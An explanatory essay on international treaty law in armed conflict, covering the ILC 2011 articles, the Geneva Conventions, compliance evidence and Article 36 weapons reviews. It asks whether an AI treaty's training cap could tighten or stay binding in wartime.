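# Treaty duties that begin or tighten in armed conflict, and whether an AI treaty could use them

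## How war affects treaties, and duties that begin with it

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most treaties make no provision for war. A few contain duties that take effect or become stricter only once fighting starts, and a handful keep a state from leaving while it is at war. Those few are relevant to artificial intelligence because, if states agreed to limit how they train and use AI systems, a war between them would give each side a strong reason to break the limits. Could they write an AI treaty whose limits tighten when war begins, and would it bind them under international law?

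A state that has accepted a treaty is a party to it. Termination ends the treaty for every party, while withdrawal removes one party and leaves the others bound to each other. Suspension only pauses duties, so a state that suspends a treaty limit during a war must observe it again afterwards.

An AI treaty could limit training, deployment, or both. A training run is a computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Published draft AI treaties include a training cap, which limits the FLOP that anyone may use in one run. Deployment limits would govern what states and companies do with a model once it exists.

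The term "armed conflict" needs the most care because it is the most likely trigger, the fact or decision that brings a wartime duty into effect. Lawyers usually take the definition from a 1995 ruling in the case of Duško Tadić, before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeals judges held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. One also exists when a government and organised armed groups, or several such groups within one state, engage in protracted armed violence. Nobody has to declare war. The judges added that international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting, applies from the start of the conflict. It continues to apply after the shooting stops, until the parties reach a general peace or, in an internal conflict, a settlement. The IRMCT's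 *Temporal scope* reproduces this passage (the IRMCT took over the tribunal's remaining work).

A wartime clause is a treaty provision that changes the parties' duties when an armed conflict begins. Under that definition of armed conflict, the threshold for triggering the clause is low between states and higher within a state, because only internal violence has to be protracted.

### The decline of automatic termination

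Well into the nineteenth century, the usual view was that war ended every treaty between the two sides. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, quotes an 1817 British case, *The Louis*, as the extreme statement of this view in its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011). In that case, the High Court of Admiralty called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations "are dissipated by the first hostility". Six years later, however, the United States Supreme Court held that war at most suspends treaties that create permanent rights and deal with war as well as peace. In *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, the international lawyer Zrilič (2022) traces the shift towards the position that most treaties survive war to the Lieber Code, the instructions issued to the Union army in 1863.

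Courts need a way to decide which treaties survive a war. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929), a dispute over a clause of the 1794 Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States, the Supreme Court acknowledged that the law was "still in the making" and sorted treaties by subject. It said that war annuls treaties of friendship and alliance, but that boundary treaties, cessions of territory and provisions on what the parties shall do in a state of war remain in force. Benjamin Cardozo, as a judge in New York, had preferred to ask of each provision whether it was inconsistent with the policy or safety of the nation in the emergency of war.

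Scholars were similarly divided. One school asked what the parties had intended, and the other asked whether a state could keep performing the treaty while fighting. Zrilič reads the Commission's articles as combining the two approaches.

An ordinary AI treaty would do badly under either approach. If its drafters did not address war, there is no intention to find. If a belligerent (a state that is a party to an armed conflict) believes that a larger model would help it win, a training cap looks very much like the kind of provision Cardozo had in mind. Lawyers have also generally regarded "political" treaties, in which Zrilič includes disarmament treaties, as ending when war starts, because they depend on normal relations between the parties. A clause on what the parties must do during a war has a much better claim to survive under *Karnuth*'s classification.

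The number of parties also matters. After the Second World War, the British and American governments both held that war had only suspended non-political multilateral treaties between opposing belligerents, not abolished them. An American letter of January 1948, which the International Law Commission (2011) quotes, added that such treaties had stayed in force among neutral states, between belligerents and neutrals, and between states fighting on the same side. So a war between two parties to a large AI treaty need not release the rest, though it might still release the two at war, whose conduct the others most wanted to restrain.

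### War as the event that switches a duty on

Rules on whether a treaty survives war solve only part of the problem. A treaty that tightens in war also needs the outbreak of war to bring a duty into effect, and the clearest authority for that is the Institut de Droit International's *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985). The Institut is a private association of international lawyers. Its resolutions are not binding, but governments and UN lawyers have drawn on them, and several of the Commission's articles started from this one.

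Under Article 2 of the resolution, war does not automatically end or suspend treaties between the parties to the conflict. Under Article 3, the outbreak of an armed conflict "renders operative" treaties between them that are to operate during an armed conflict, either by their express terms or because of their nature or purpose.

The parties accept the treaty in peacetime and are bound by it from then on, but its wartime duties apply only when fighting starts. No new signature or vote is needed. Article 3 adds that the treaty becomes operative "in accordance with" its own provisions. War therefore only meets the condition for the duties to apply, and the treaty's text must settle everything else, including who owes each duty, to whom, and when it ends.

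It would be much safer for an AI treaty to state expressly which duties apply in armed conflict, because a cap on computation lacks the obvious wartime purpose of a treaty on prisoners of war. Even then, a civil war of any length would not bring treaty duties into operation under Article 3 of the Institut de Droit International's resolution, which defines armed conflict for its own purposes as a state of war or an international conflict.

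The International Law Commission's own text concerns whether treaties continue and does not repeat Article 3, but the Commission accepted the underlying idea. It observes in its commentary that neutrality under a treaty becomes fully operational only when other states go to war, which is the situation the parties created it for.

### The 2011 articles in the order a lawyer applies them

The Commission began work on the subject in 2004 and adopted eighteen articles and an annex in 2011. Lucius Caflisch completed the project as its special rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting. His *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* explains the order of the central provisions, Articles 3 to 7. Anyone who wants to know whether a treaty still binds during a war starts with the treaty itself and looks outside it only if the text gives no answer.

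Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not *ipso facto*, by that fact alone, terminate or suspend a treaty, either between belligerents or between a belligerent and a state outside the conflict. The International Law Commission considered a positive presumption that treaties continue but rejected it, partly out of concern that it might not reflect existing law. Article 3 therefore removes the old assumption that war terminates treaties without establishing a presumption that they continue.

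Under Article 4, if a treaty contains provisions on how it operates in armed conflict, those provisions apply. For an AI treaty, this is the most important of the eighteen articles. The Commission conceded that the article might look redundant but kept it for clarity. It also remarked that drafters rarely say what they want to happen in war, and called doing so in the treaty itself "a practice worth encouraging".

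States have long specified in treaties how war will affect them. A 1785 treaty of friendship and commerce between Prussia and the United States provided that war would not affect its humanitarian provisions. A modern investment treaty between Germany and Papua New Guinea provides that it remains in force if the two states come into conflict. Nothing in Article 4 prevents the parties from agreeing that a duty will become stricter in armed conflict, instead of simply continuing or ending.

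If the treaty's text does not settle the matter, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation apply under Article 5, chiefly those of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The International Law Commission left out any reference to the parties' intention, which had been controversial among governments, and kept to the treaty's objective meaning.

When drafters don't say whether a treaty continues during war, results can differ widely. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia considered a 1993 protocol under which Ethiopia owed pensions to former state employees who had become Eritrean. The commission held that the war had suspended the protocol because its text showed no plain intention to keep it in force during hostilities.

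*Guris v. Syria*, decided in 2020, reached the opposite result. A Turkish company had built cement plants in Syria and lost them to armed groups, and Syria argued that the civil war had suspended its investment treaty with Turkey. The tribunal, the first international one to apply the Commission's articles, rejected that argument. Syria had given no notice of suspension. The tribunal also inferred from the treaty's clause on war losses and its promise to protect investments that the treaty was meant to go on applying in wartime.

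Zrilič thinks the inference was too quick, because the two provisions cover particular kinds of harm and do not show that every other provision was meant for wartime as well. Under Article 11 of the Commission's text, states can sometimes separate one part of a treaty from the rest, but the tribunal never considered doing so. The criticism is persuasive, and an AI treaty could raise the same problem. Suppose the parties add a wartime clause on military deployment but do not say whether the training cap applies in wartime. One tribunal might treat the clause as proof that the whole treaty continues, while another might keep the clause and let the cap lapse. The drafters can avoid this dispute by stating which provisions continue in wartime, which change, and which do not apply.

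Article 6 applies when interpreting a treaty does not settle whether it remains in force during a conflict. The relevant factors include the nature of the treaty, including its subject matter, purpose and number of parties. They also include the conflict's territorial extent, intensity and duration and, in a civil war, the degree of outside involvement. The list is open-ended, and the Commission gave the factors no fixed weight. This is a reasonable guide for a court but close to useless for a defence ministry deciding overnight whether a cap on AI training still binds it.

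Article 7 refers to an annex listing twelve categories of treaty whose subject matter suggests that they continue, in whole or in part, during armed conflict. The list begins with treaties on the law of armed conflict. It also includes treaties that fix boundaries or permanent regimes, multilateral law-making treaties, and treaties on human rights, the environment and diplomatic relations. Even for these categories, the International Law Commission claimed only "weak and rebuttable presumptions".

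The annex does not list arms control as a category, but the list is only indicative, so the omission does not rule out an AI treaty. Such a treaty might also fit a category that is listed. Its supporters could call it a multilateral law-making treaty. If it created an inspectorate, they could cite the entry for treaties that set up international organisations, although that entry would protect the institution more clearly than it would protect the cap.

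American practice suggests how a government might read a treaty that does not say whether it applies in war. In 1963 the General Counsel of the US Department of Defense concluded, in an opinion the International Law Commission quotes, that the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty did not prohibit the use of nuclear weapons in war. The General Counsel reasoned that treaties outlawing weapons in war normally state expressly that they apply in wartime, because war might otherwise suspend them, and that since this treaty had no such language, readers must presume it did not prohibit wartime use. If an AI treaty also lacked such language, a government that wanted to train a larger model than the treaty allowed could make almost the same argument during a war.

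### Self-defence and aggression

An express clause resolves most of these difficulties, but one that is specific to war remains. Under Article 14, a state exercising its right of self-defence under the UN Charter may suspend all or part of a treaty to the extent that the treaty's operation is incompatible with that right. The rule is meant to stop an aggressor from attacking a neighbour and then demanding that the victim keep commitments that hamper its defence.

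A state under attack could use this to argue that its enemy is training military models without restraint, and that a cap preventing a response is incompatible with self-defence. In a war where each side claims to be the victim, both would make this argument, and a limit that was supposed to tighten would stop binding the two states it was written to restrain.

Article 14, however, permits only suspension, not termination, and does not extend to civil wars. The International Law Commission also explains that the right to suspend does not prevail over treaty provisions designed to apply in armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions, which an attacked state must observe like any other. A clause that expressly tightened AI limits in wartime would fit the wording of that exception, but it is less clear whether it would fit the reasoning. The Geneva Conventions protect people in the power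 of an enemy, whereas a training cap restricts a state's means of fighting, and a government under attack will argue that this difference matters. The drafters would do well to state in the clause that it binds a state acting in self-defence.

Under Article 15, a state that commits aggression may not terminate, suspend or withdraw from a treaty because of the resulting conflict if doing so would benefit that state. So an aggressor could not start a war and then cite the war as its reason for abandoning a training cap.

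In practice, Article 15 depends heavily on the UN Security Council, which is responsible for determining who the aggressor is. The International Law Commission acknowledges that the situation remains "in limbo" until the Council does so. The United States, China and Russia are permanent members with a veto, so a finding of aggression against any of them is improbable. Article 15 is therefore weakest against the states that an AI treaty would most need to bind.

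A second gap is that Article 15 covers only withdrawal as a consequence of the conflict, while many treaties let a party leave on notice for reasons of its own. A state that uses such a clause can claim that its exit is unrelated to the war. Governments seem to prefer ordinary exits. Ukraine ended its friendship treaty with Russia in 2018 by declining to renew it and citing Russia's material breach. It did not claim that the fighting since 2014 had already ended the treaty, though Zrilič argues that it could have. Article 18 also preserves other grounds for release, such as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

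### The standing of the articles

The 2011 articles are not a binding treaty. The Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and consider a convention later, but no convention has followed. Several delegations opposed one during a 2014 debate in the Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 69th session*. In 2017 the United States described the articles as a resource that states may consider. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict* reports that delegates were still arguing that year over whether civil wars should affect treaties in the same way as wars between states.

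The UN General Assembly invited states to use the articles as a reference in *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2017), and decided to return to the subject "at an appropriate time". It had not done so by late 2026. The topic is not on the agenda in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*, which covers meetings in October and November 2026.

Some of the content may bind states anyway as customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently follow a practice they regard as obligatory. The *Guris* tribunal treated Article 3 as custom, and its principle has wide support. Zrilič considers the customary status of the annex and the duty to give notice of suspension much more doubtful. States can write the rules they want into an AI treaty without waiting for that debate to end, because their consent makes those rules binding between them.

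### Five patterns

Existing treaties offer several models for such a text. They differ in what happens to a party's duties when an armed conflict begins.

- Some duties begin in war. A state's duties towards prisoners of war under the Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the standard example.
- Some tighten. The Montreux Convention of 1936 restricts warships in the Turkish Straits at all times, and in a war in which Turkey is neutral it generally closes the Straits to the warships of belligerents.
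- Some stay the same. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a state to review the legality of new weapons in peace and war alike.
- Some relax. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a suspension clause, which allowed a party at war to stop observing most of its limits on warships until hostilities ended.
- Some cannot be left. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 has an exit lock: a state that is fighting when its notice period runs out remains bound until the conflict is over.

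One treaty can combine several of these. An AI treaty whose limits tighten in war would probably also need an exit lock, because otherwise a belligerent could avoid the stricter cap by leaving the treaty.

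## The Geneva Conventions: rules that start with the fighting

States accept the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 in peacetime, but most of the duties in them apply only once an armed conflict begins. The First Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, the Second protects those at sea, the Third covers prisoners of war, and the Fourth covers civilians in enemy hands. Every state has joined all four, but fewer have joined the two Additional Protocols of 1977. Protocol I adds rules for international conflicts, including rules on attacks, and Protocol II adds rules for some civil wars.

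An AI treaty could fairly easily copy the way the Conventions take effect, but it would be much harder to copy the reason they still bind a state whose enemy ignores them.

### Facts as the trigger

Articles with the same wording in all four Conventions are called common articles. Under common Article 2, the Conventions apply to declared war and to any other armed conflict between parties, "even if the state of war is not recognized by one of them". Russia calls its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", but that does not affect whether the Conventions apply.

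The drafters chose the term "armed conflict" to prevent this kind of evasion. In a 1952 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that visits prisoners under the Conventions, pointed out that a government can always call an attack a police action or self-defence and argue almost endlessly about the meaning of "war". The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) quotes that passage and sets out the test the organisation uses today.

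Between states, any hostile use of force is enough to start an international armed conflict, even a skirmish between two patrols or an attack that the victim never answers. Force used by mistake does not count, and neither does selling or donating weapons to a belligerent. Experts generally agree that a cyber operation with physical effects like those of a bomb would start a conflict, but the law is unsettled on operations that only disable digital infrastructure. A state can also enter a conflict through an armed group if it equips and finances the group and helps plan its military activity.

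Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) dispute this low threshold, which they call the "first shot formula". They argue that the targeted killing of military personnel on a third state's territory does not by itself start an international armed conflict.

Both sides owe the same duties from the same moment, no matter who started the fighting or whether they had a right to.

No central authority rules on whether a conflict exists. Each government decides which law governs its operations. The ICRC reaches its own view and usually tells the parties and the public, but its view does not bind them. Because the trigger is factual, a government cannot block the rules by refusing to recognise a war, but it has plenty of room to dispute the facts. The same would be true under an AI treaty that borrowed the wording of common Article 2, and a government would have more to gain from disputing the facts if a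 conflict meant a tighter limit on its own AI programme.

### Civil wars

Common Article 3 sets a few minimum duties for conflicts that are not between states. Protocol II adds to them but covers fewer conflicts. The thresholds, from lowest to highest, are as follows.

| Rules | Who must be fighting | What the fighting must amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Full Conventions (common Article 2) | Two or more states | Any hostile resort to armed force |
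| Common Article 3 | A state and an organised armed group, or two such groups | Violence more intense than riots or banditry |
| Protocol II | The armed forces of a state party and an organised group, on that state's territory | The common Article 3 level, by a group with responsible command and enough territory to sustain operations and apply the Protocol |

Courts look for signs of organisation, such as a command structure, a headquarters, or an ability to plan operations and negotiate a ceasefire. To judge intensity, they consider factors such as the weapons used, the casualties and the number of people who have fled. No single sign is essential. The *Tadić* judges spoke of "protracted" violence, but the ICRC reads this mainly as a requirement of intensity. Brief fighting can qualify if it is severe enough, though a single attack almost never will.

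The duties vary with the threshold. Common Article 3 requires humane treatment of people taking no active part in the fighting, and bans murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a fair trial. In an international conflict the ICRC has a right to visit prisoners of war, but in a civil war it may only offer its services. If two militias fight each other, or if a rebel force holds no ground, common Article 3 applies but Protocol II does not. Protocol II has a higher threshold because it requires more of an armed group, so it applies only to groups with the means to comply.

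### When the rules stop applying

The end of a conflict is also a question of fact. For international conflicts, the ICRC looks for a "general close of military operations", meaning that the fighting has stopped and the armies are no longer regrouping or redeploying in ways that suggest it will resume. A ceasefire may not meet this test, and a peace treaty does not always mean that hostilities have ended.

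Some duties last longer. A prisoner of war keeps the protection of the Third Convention until final release and repatriation, even if that takes years. Other duties, including some on clearing leftover munitions, begin only when the fighting is over. Wartime law under the Conventions therefore has no single end date. An AI treaty would need similar care over when its duties end, because a belligerent that had trained a prohibited model could keep and use it after the ceasefire if the wartime limit lapsed.

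### Duties in peace, at the outbreak and in each attack

Common Article 2 refers to provisions that states must implement in peacetime. States must spread knowledge of the Conventions as widely as possible and include them in military training. They must also pass criminal laws against grave breaches, such as the wilful killing or torture of prisoners, and must prosecute or extradite suspects. Protocol I adds the duty to review new weapons. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC reported that it had added 142 national laws and court cases to its public database between June 2020 and April 2022. This is evidence of legislative and judicial activity, but it does not measure how armies behave.

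Other duties begin when an international conflict breaks out. Article 122 of the Third Convention requires each belligerent to set up a national information bureau to collect and pass on information about the prisoners the belligerent holds. A neutral state that receives prisoners must do the same. Belligerents must admit the ICRC to the places where they hold prisoners. Each must also arrange for a Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after its interests and monitors how the enemy treats its people.

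A national information bureau that is set up only when war begins will lose track of people. The ICRC's *Note on the National Information Bureau* (2025) therefore advises governments to prepare in peacetime by agreeing standard forms, giving the bureau authority to demand information and checking that its systems work with those of allies. Verifying an AI treaty would take even more preparation. Inspectors would need to know where the large data centres were before a war, because they could hardly find them all once the owners were fighting.

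A third set of duties applies to each attack. Protocol I contains the main rules:

- Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions include checking the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

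The United States has not joined Protocol I but accepts its basic principles as customary law. These can be hard to apply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, Yordanova observes that fighting in cities and the use of private contractors blur the line between combatants and civilians, and that AI may blur it further. Because these duties depend on judgements about particular attacks, officials cannot fulfil them in advance. A cap on AI training would be simpler to apply, because it only requires checking whether a training run exceeds a set number.

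### One captured soldier

Suppose soldiers of state B capture a sergeant from state A on the third day of a war that neither has declared. The Third Convention already applies. Under questioning, the sergeant must give a surname, first names, rank, date of birth and service number, but may refuse to say anything else. B's officers may not use torture or any other coercion to learn more. If the sergeant is unconscious, they can identify the sergeant from an identity disc, fellow prisoners, photographs or fingerprints.

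The unit passes the details to B's information bureau "within the shortest possible period". The bureau sends them to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, a neutral clearing house for information about people separated by war. The agency forwards them to A, whose officials tell the family. The sergeant may also send a capture card to the family and the agency no later than a week after reaching a camp.

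B must keep this information current. If guards move the sergeant to another camp or to a hospital, the bureau must report the move. For a seriously wounded prisoner, it should send news every week if possible. The family can make enquiries, and if the bureau has no answer, it must look for one. The ICRC sees no excuse for withholding news of a transfer or a hospital admission, since the detaining authorities already have it.

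ICRC delegates may visit the camp, speak to the sergeant without witnesses and return as often as they wish. B can postpone a visit for imperative military necessity, but only as an exceptional and temporary measure. When active hostilities end, B must send the sergeant home without delay. If the sergeant has died, it must send a death certificate, the location of the grave and any personal belongings.

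Nearly every step depends on B. The Convention makes the duty automatic but does not ensure that anyone carries it out. The family can ask about the prisoner and the ICRC can request access, but they learn very little if B's officers never report the capture.

### Why the enemy's breach does not end the duty

If A starts killing the prisoners it holds, B still owes the sergeant everything described above. Under common Article 1, the parties undertake to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances", and Article 13 of the Third Convention prohibits reprisals against prisoners. In its commentary on common Article 1, the ICRC cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2000 judgment in *Kupreškić*, where the judges explained that humanitarian rules are duties owed to the international community as a whole, not an exchange of promises between pairs of states.

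For ordinary treaties, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a serious ("material") breach by one party can entitle others to suspend the treaty or, in some cases, end it. Article 60(5) exempts provisions protecting "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals. Without this exemption, prisoners could lose their protection because of a breach by their own government that they were in no position to prevent.

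Arms limits usually lack this protection. A state accepts a ceiling on its missiles because its rival accepts one too, and if the rival builds more, the state has lost what it bargained for. Article 60(2)(c) lets any innocent party suspend its own performance if one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example.

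A training cap looks more like a missile ceiling than a rule on prisoners, and it fits the wording of Article 60(5) poorly because a limit on computation protects people only indirectly. Its supporters could argue that a dangerous AI system might harm people everywhere, including in states that took no part in the war, so one side's breach makes the other side's restraint more valuable. That is a good argument for keeping the cap, but drafters should not rely on it to satisfy Article 60(5). Article 60(4) allows a treaty to include its own provisions on breach, so they could write that an enemy's violation does not release a belligerent from the wartime limits. A government might not obey such a clause while its enemy trained larger models.

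### Denial, Protecting Powers and access to prisoners

States have continued to deny that conflicts exist. Until 1999, French law referred to the Algerian War only as operations in North Africa. The ICRC lawyer Droege writes that the factual test leaves belligerents less room to refuse protection by denying a conflict, but that denial is "still a frequent phenomenon". A court can later use the test to reject the denial, but that is little help during the war to a prisoner held by the government making it.

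The system of Protecting Powers has largely failed, and the ICRC describes it as "almost never" used. Protecting Powers did cover British and French interests, though not Israeli ones, in the Suez crisis of 1956. When India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, a Protecting Power already in place from an earlier break in diplomatic relations continued its work. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protecting Powers* therefore slightly overstates the failure when it claims that no state has accepted the role since 1949.

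The procedure for appointing a protecting power is weak because it requires both belligerents and a neutral state to agree when the belligerents are least likely to agree on anything. To make agreement easier, Protocol I has the ICRC ask each side for a list of at least five acceptable states. In practice, the ICRC has become the substitute for protecting powers because it already exists and has its own mandate. An AI treaty that left the choice of wartime inspectors until war broke out would probably end up with no inspectors.

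Even a standing organisation needs a government's permission to enter a place of detention. In October 2022 the ICRC complained that it could not reach thousands of prisoners in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *ICRC condemns lack of access to POWs during Russia's war* quotes its statement: "We cannot access by force a place of detention."

Four years later, the ICRC still lacked access to prisoners of war in Russia. By August 2026 it had visited more than 9,800 prisoners on both sides, but mainly in Ukraine, and its last visit in Russia was in 2024, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). In Moscow in July 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, met the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and reminded officials of their duty to grant sustained access, according to the ICRC's *Russia* (2026).

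For families, the first failure is often that no notice of capture arrives. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners of war face prosecution. One soldier's wife said that Russia moved captives to another prison whenever their families found them, which cut off contact again. An information bureau is supposed to report such transfers. The ICRC invites families to write letters, which it hands to the detaining authorities, but its *Ukraine* (2026) addresses this offer to the families of confirmed prisoners.

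Ukraine's conduct, however, is some evidence that a non-reciprocal duty can work as intended. Ukraine has continued to admit the ICRC, which has reported regular access to a camp in Lviv holding Russian prisoners, although Russia has not given similar access in return. Ukraine also has other reasons to allow visits, including its dependence on foreign support, so its conduct does not show that the legal duty alone was enough.

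### Evidence on compliance

In a post on the Conventions' 75th anniversary, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) points out that individual wars give a skewed picture of compliance, because the news covers violations but usually not restraint. PRIO adds that both states and armed groups often comply, at least when doing so does not significantly reduce their military capabilities. That condition is worrying for an AI treaty, since a belligerent might expect a training cap to reduce its capabilities significantly.

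In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) tried to measure compliance across all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He scored each belligerent's conduct toward each enemy on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, chemical and biological weapons, and aerial bombing. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. Researchers rated the seriousness and frequency of violations on separate four-point scales, and Morrow combined the ratings into four levels of compliance.

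| Level | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 385 | 41% |
| High compliance | 306 | 32% |
| Low compliance | 195 | 21% |
| Noncompliance | 61 | 6% |

Warring states complied fully or largely in nearly three-quarters of the 947 cases. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Morrow counted a state as compliant on chemical and biological weapons if specialist histories did not mention any use, which includes many wars in which nobody may have considered using them. A high score also doesn't prove that the law caused the restraint. Aerial bombing had a better record than the treatment of prisoners, although by Morrow's account no treaty on bombing had ever entered into force.

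His data also show that enemies tend to behave alike, even though the law forbids a state to mistreat prisoners in retaliation. In a larger set of 1,066 cases, the two sides had the same level of compliance in 580 and differed by more than one level in only 76. Because Morrow scored each war as a whole, the figures cannot show who broke the rules first or whether the other side was retaliating, and some wars may have been more brutal for everyone.

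The effect of joining a treaty is less clear. Morrow's simple comparison found little difference between states that had ratified the relevant treaty and those that had not. His fuller statistical analysis in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that democracies were more likely to comply if they had ratified, while ratification had no effect on other states' behaviour. When both enemies had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct. On this evidence, China's signature on an AI treaty would be a poor guide to its conduct in a war, but having both China and its enemy in the treaty might still matter.

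Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. But a separate statistical analysis of wars between states from 1900 to 2003 found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions carried out fewer deliberate killings of civilians than other states did, even when both sides had joined.

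Compliance varies widely by subject. In Morrow's data it was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, which he attributes to how much opportunity individual soldiers have to break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. A very large training run needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and someone's approval, so compliance with a training cap should be closer to that for chemical weapons than to that for civilians. But governments may have more reason to break a training cap than they had to use gas, because gas seldom decided battles and they may expect more from a better AI model.

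Morrow's formal model helps to explain why that expectation matters. A state compares the extra cost of a violation, such as enemy retaliation, with the extra chance of winning the next battle that the violation brings. It breaks the rule if

extra cost ÷ extra chance of winning < value of winning the battle − value of losing it.

If this holds on the first day of a war, the state has no reason to wait. If it does not, it may come to hold later for the side close to victory, because the next battle could end the war and remove the threat of retaliation. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that violations tend to occur early. The incentive to start early would be even stronger for AI training, because a large model takes months to train and a belligerent that wanted one for the war would have to begin almost at once. The pressure to break a wartime training cap would therefore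 be greatest in the first weeks, so inspectors would need to be in place before the fighting started.

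## Legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, states that have joined the Protocol must check whether any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt would be lawful to use. This duty is the same in peace and war, so it is a poor model for a wartime clause. It is still a useful precedent for an AI treaty because it applies while engineers are developing a weapon, and limits on AI training would also have to apply before anyone uses the model.

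The idea of reviewing new weapons is older than the Protocol. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, governments reserved the right to consider future improvements in weapons. Lawand (2006) writes in the ICRC handbook *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* that Sweden and the United States had formal reviews by 1974, three years before the Protocol.

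When governments were drafting the Protocol, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The proposal attracted little support, as the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Article 36 instead leaves the assessment to the state that wants the weapon.

### How a review works

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review. Lawand reads it as requiring at least a formal procedure that is always ready to operate. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads it less strictly. He thinks a government can form a committee for a single weapon or leave the decision to one official, and that even a commander in the field can carry out a review with a legal adviser's help.

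By 2006 six states had shared their review procedures with the ICRC. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States made a senior military lawyer responsible. Any reviewer will need advice from engineers, doctors and environmental experts. For that reason Buchan doubts that a commander could properly review a complex AI system, even with a lawyer at hand.

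The reviewers must first decide whether Article 36 covers the item at all. It applies to weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the Protocol does not define these terms. Buchan gives the usual meanings:

- A weapon is an instrument that can carry out an attack, meaning an act of violence against the adversary. It includes any sensors and software that are integral to it. Some states also count software that deletes data or disables a network.
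- A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack.
- A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones. A soldier's tactics in a particular fight do not count.

The duty to review starts as soon as a state studies a weapon, including when it pays a company or university to do the research. A light check may be enough at that stage, with a closer one during development and a shorter one before the weapon enters service. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. A weapon is new if the buyer has never had it, even if other armies have used it for years. An old weapon needs another review if someone alters its function or the state joins a treaty that may affect its legality.

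Reviewers then check the weapon against every rule of international law that binds their state. They look first for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then apply the general rules, including the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Human rights and environmental law can also matter. Reviewers have to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

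Lawyers disagree about how to review a weapon that no specific rule covers. For such cases, the Martens clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war, refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawand thinks reviewers should consider those principles directly. Buchan finds too little support for this among states and uses the clause only to help interpret other rules. If Lawand is right, a weapon that selects human targets by itself would be much harder to approve.

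Reviewers must check a new weapon against all the treaties their state has joined, which could include an AI treaty. If that treaty banned the use of certain models in combat, reviewers would have to apply the ban to each new system. They could not enforce a training cap in the same way, because Article 36 covers only whether using the weapon would be unlawful. A model trained beyond the cap could still pass review unless the treaty also prohibited using it.

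Lawand argues that a state must stop developing or buying a weapon if every normal use of it would be unlawful. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* insists that governments act on the finding. Reviewers can also ask for design changes or approve a weapon with conditions, which the armed forces should write into their rules of engagement. Buchan suggests, for example, that reviewers could allow an autonomous incendiary weapon only against structures and vehicles with nobody in them. In Sweden and the United States, a higher authority can reconsider the reviewers' decision.

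### The dispute over custom, and how many states comply

More than 170 states are parties to Protocol I, but the United States and Israel are not. Article 36 binds those two only if it has also become customary law.

The evidence that Article 36 is customary law is weak. Custom is hard to prove once most states have joined a treaty, because few remain outside it whose behaviour could show that the rule exists independently. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. Courts sometimes treat very wide membership as evidence of custom in itself, but Buchan sees two obstacles to doing that with Article 36. Most parties do not seem to carry out reviews, and the two non-parties known to do so, the United States and Israel, do not accept a legal duty. The United States has expressly denied that Article 36 is customary law and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel has called reviews the best way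 for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called them obligatory.

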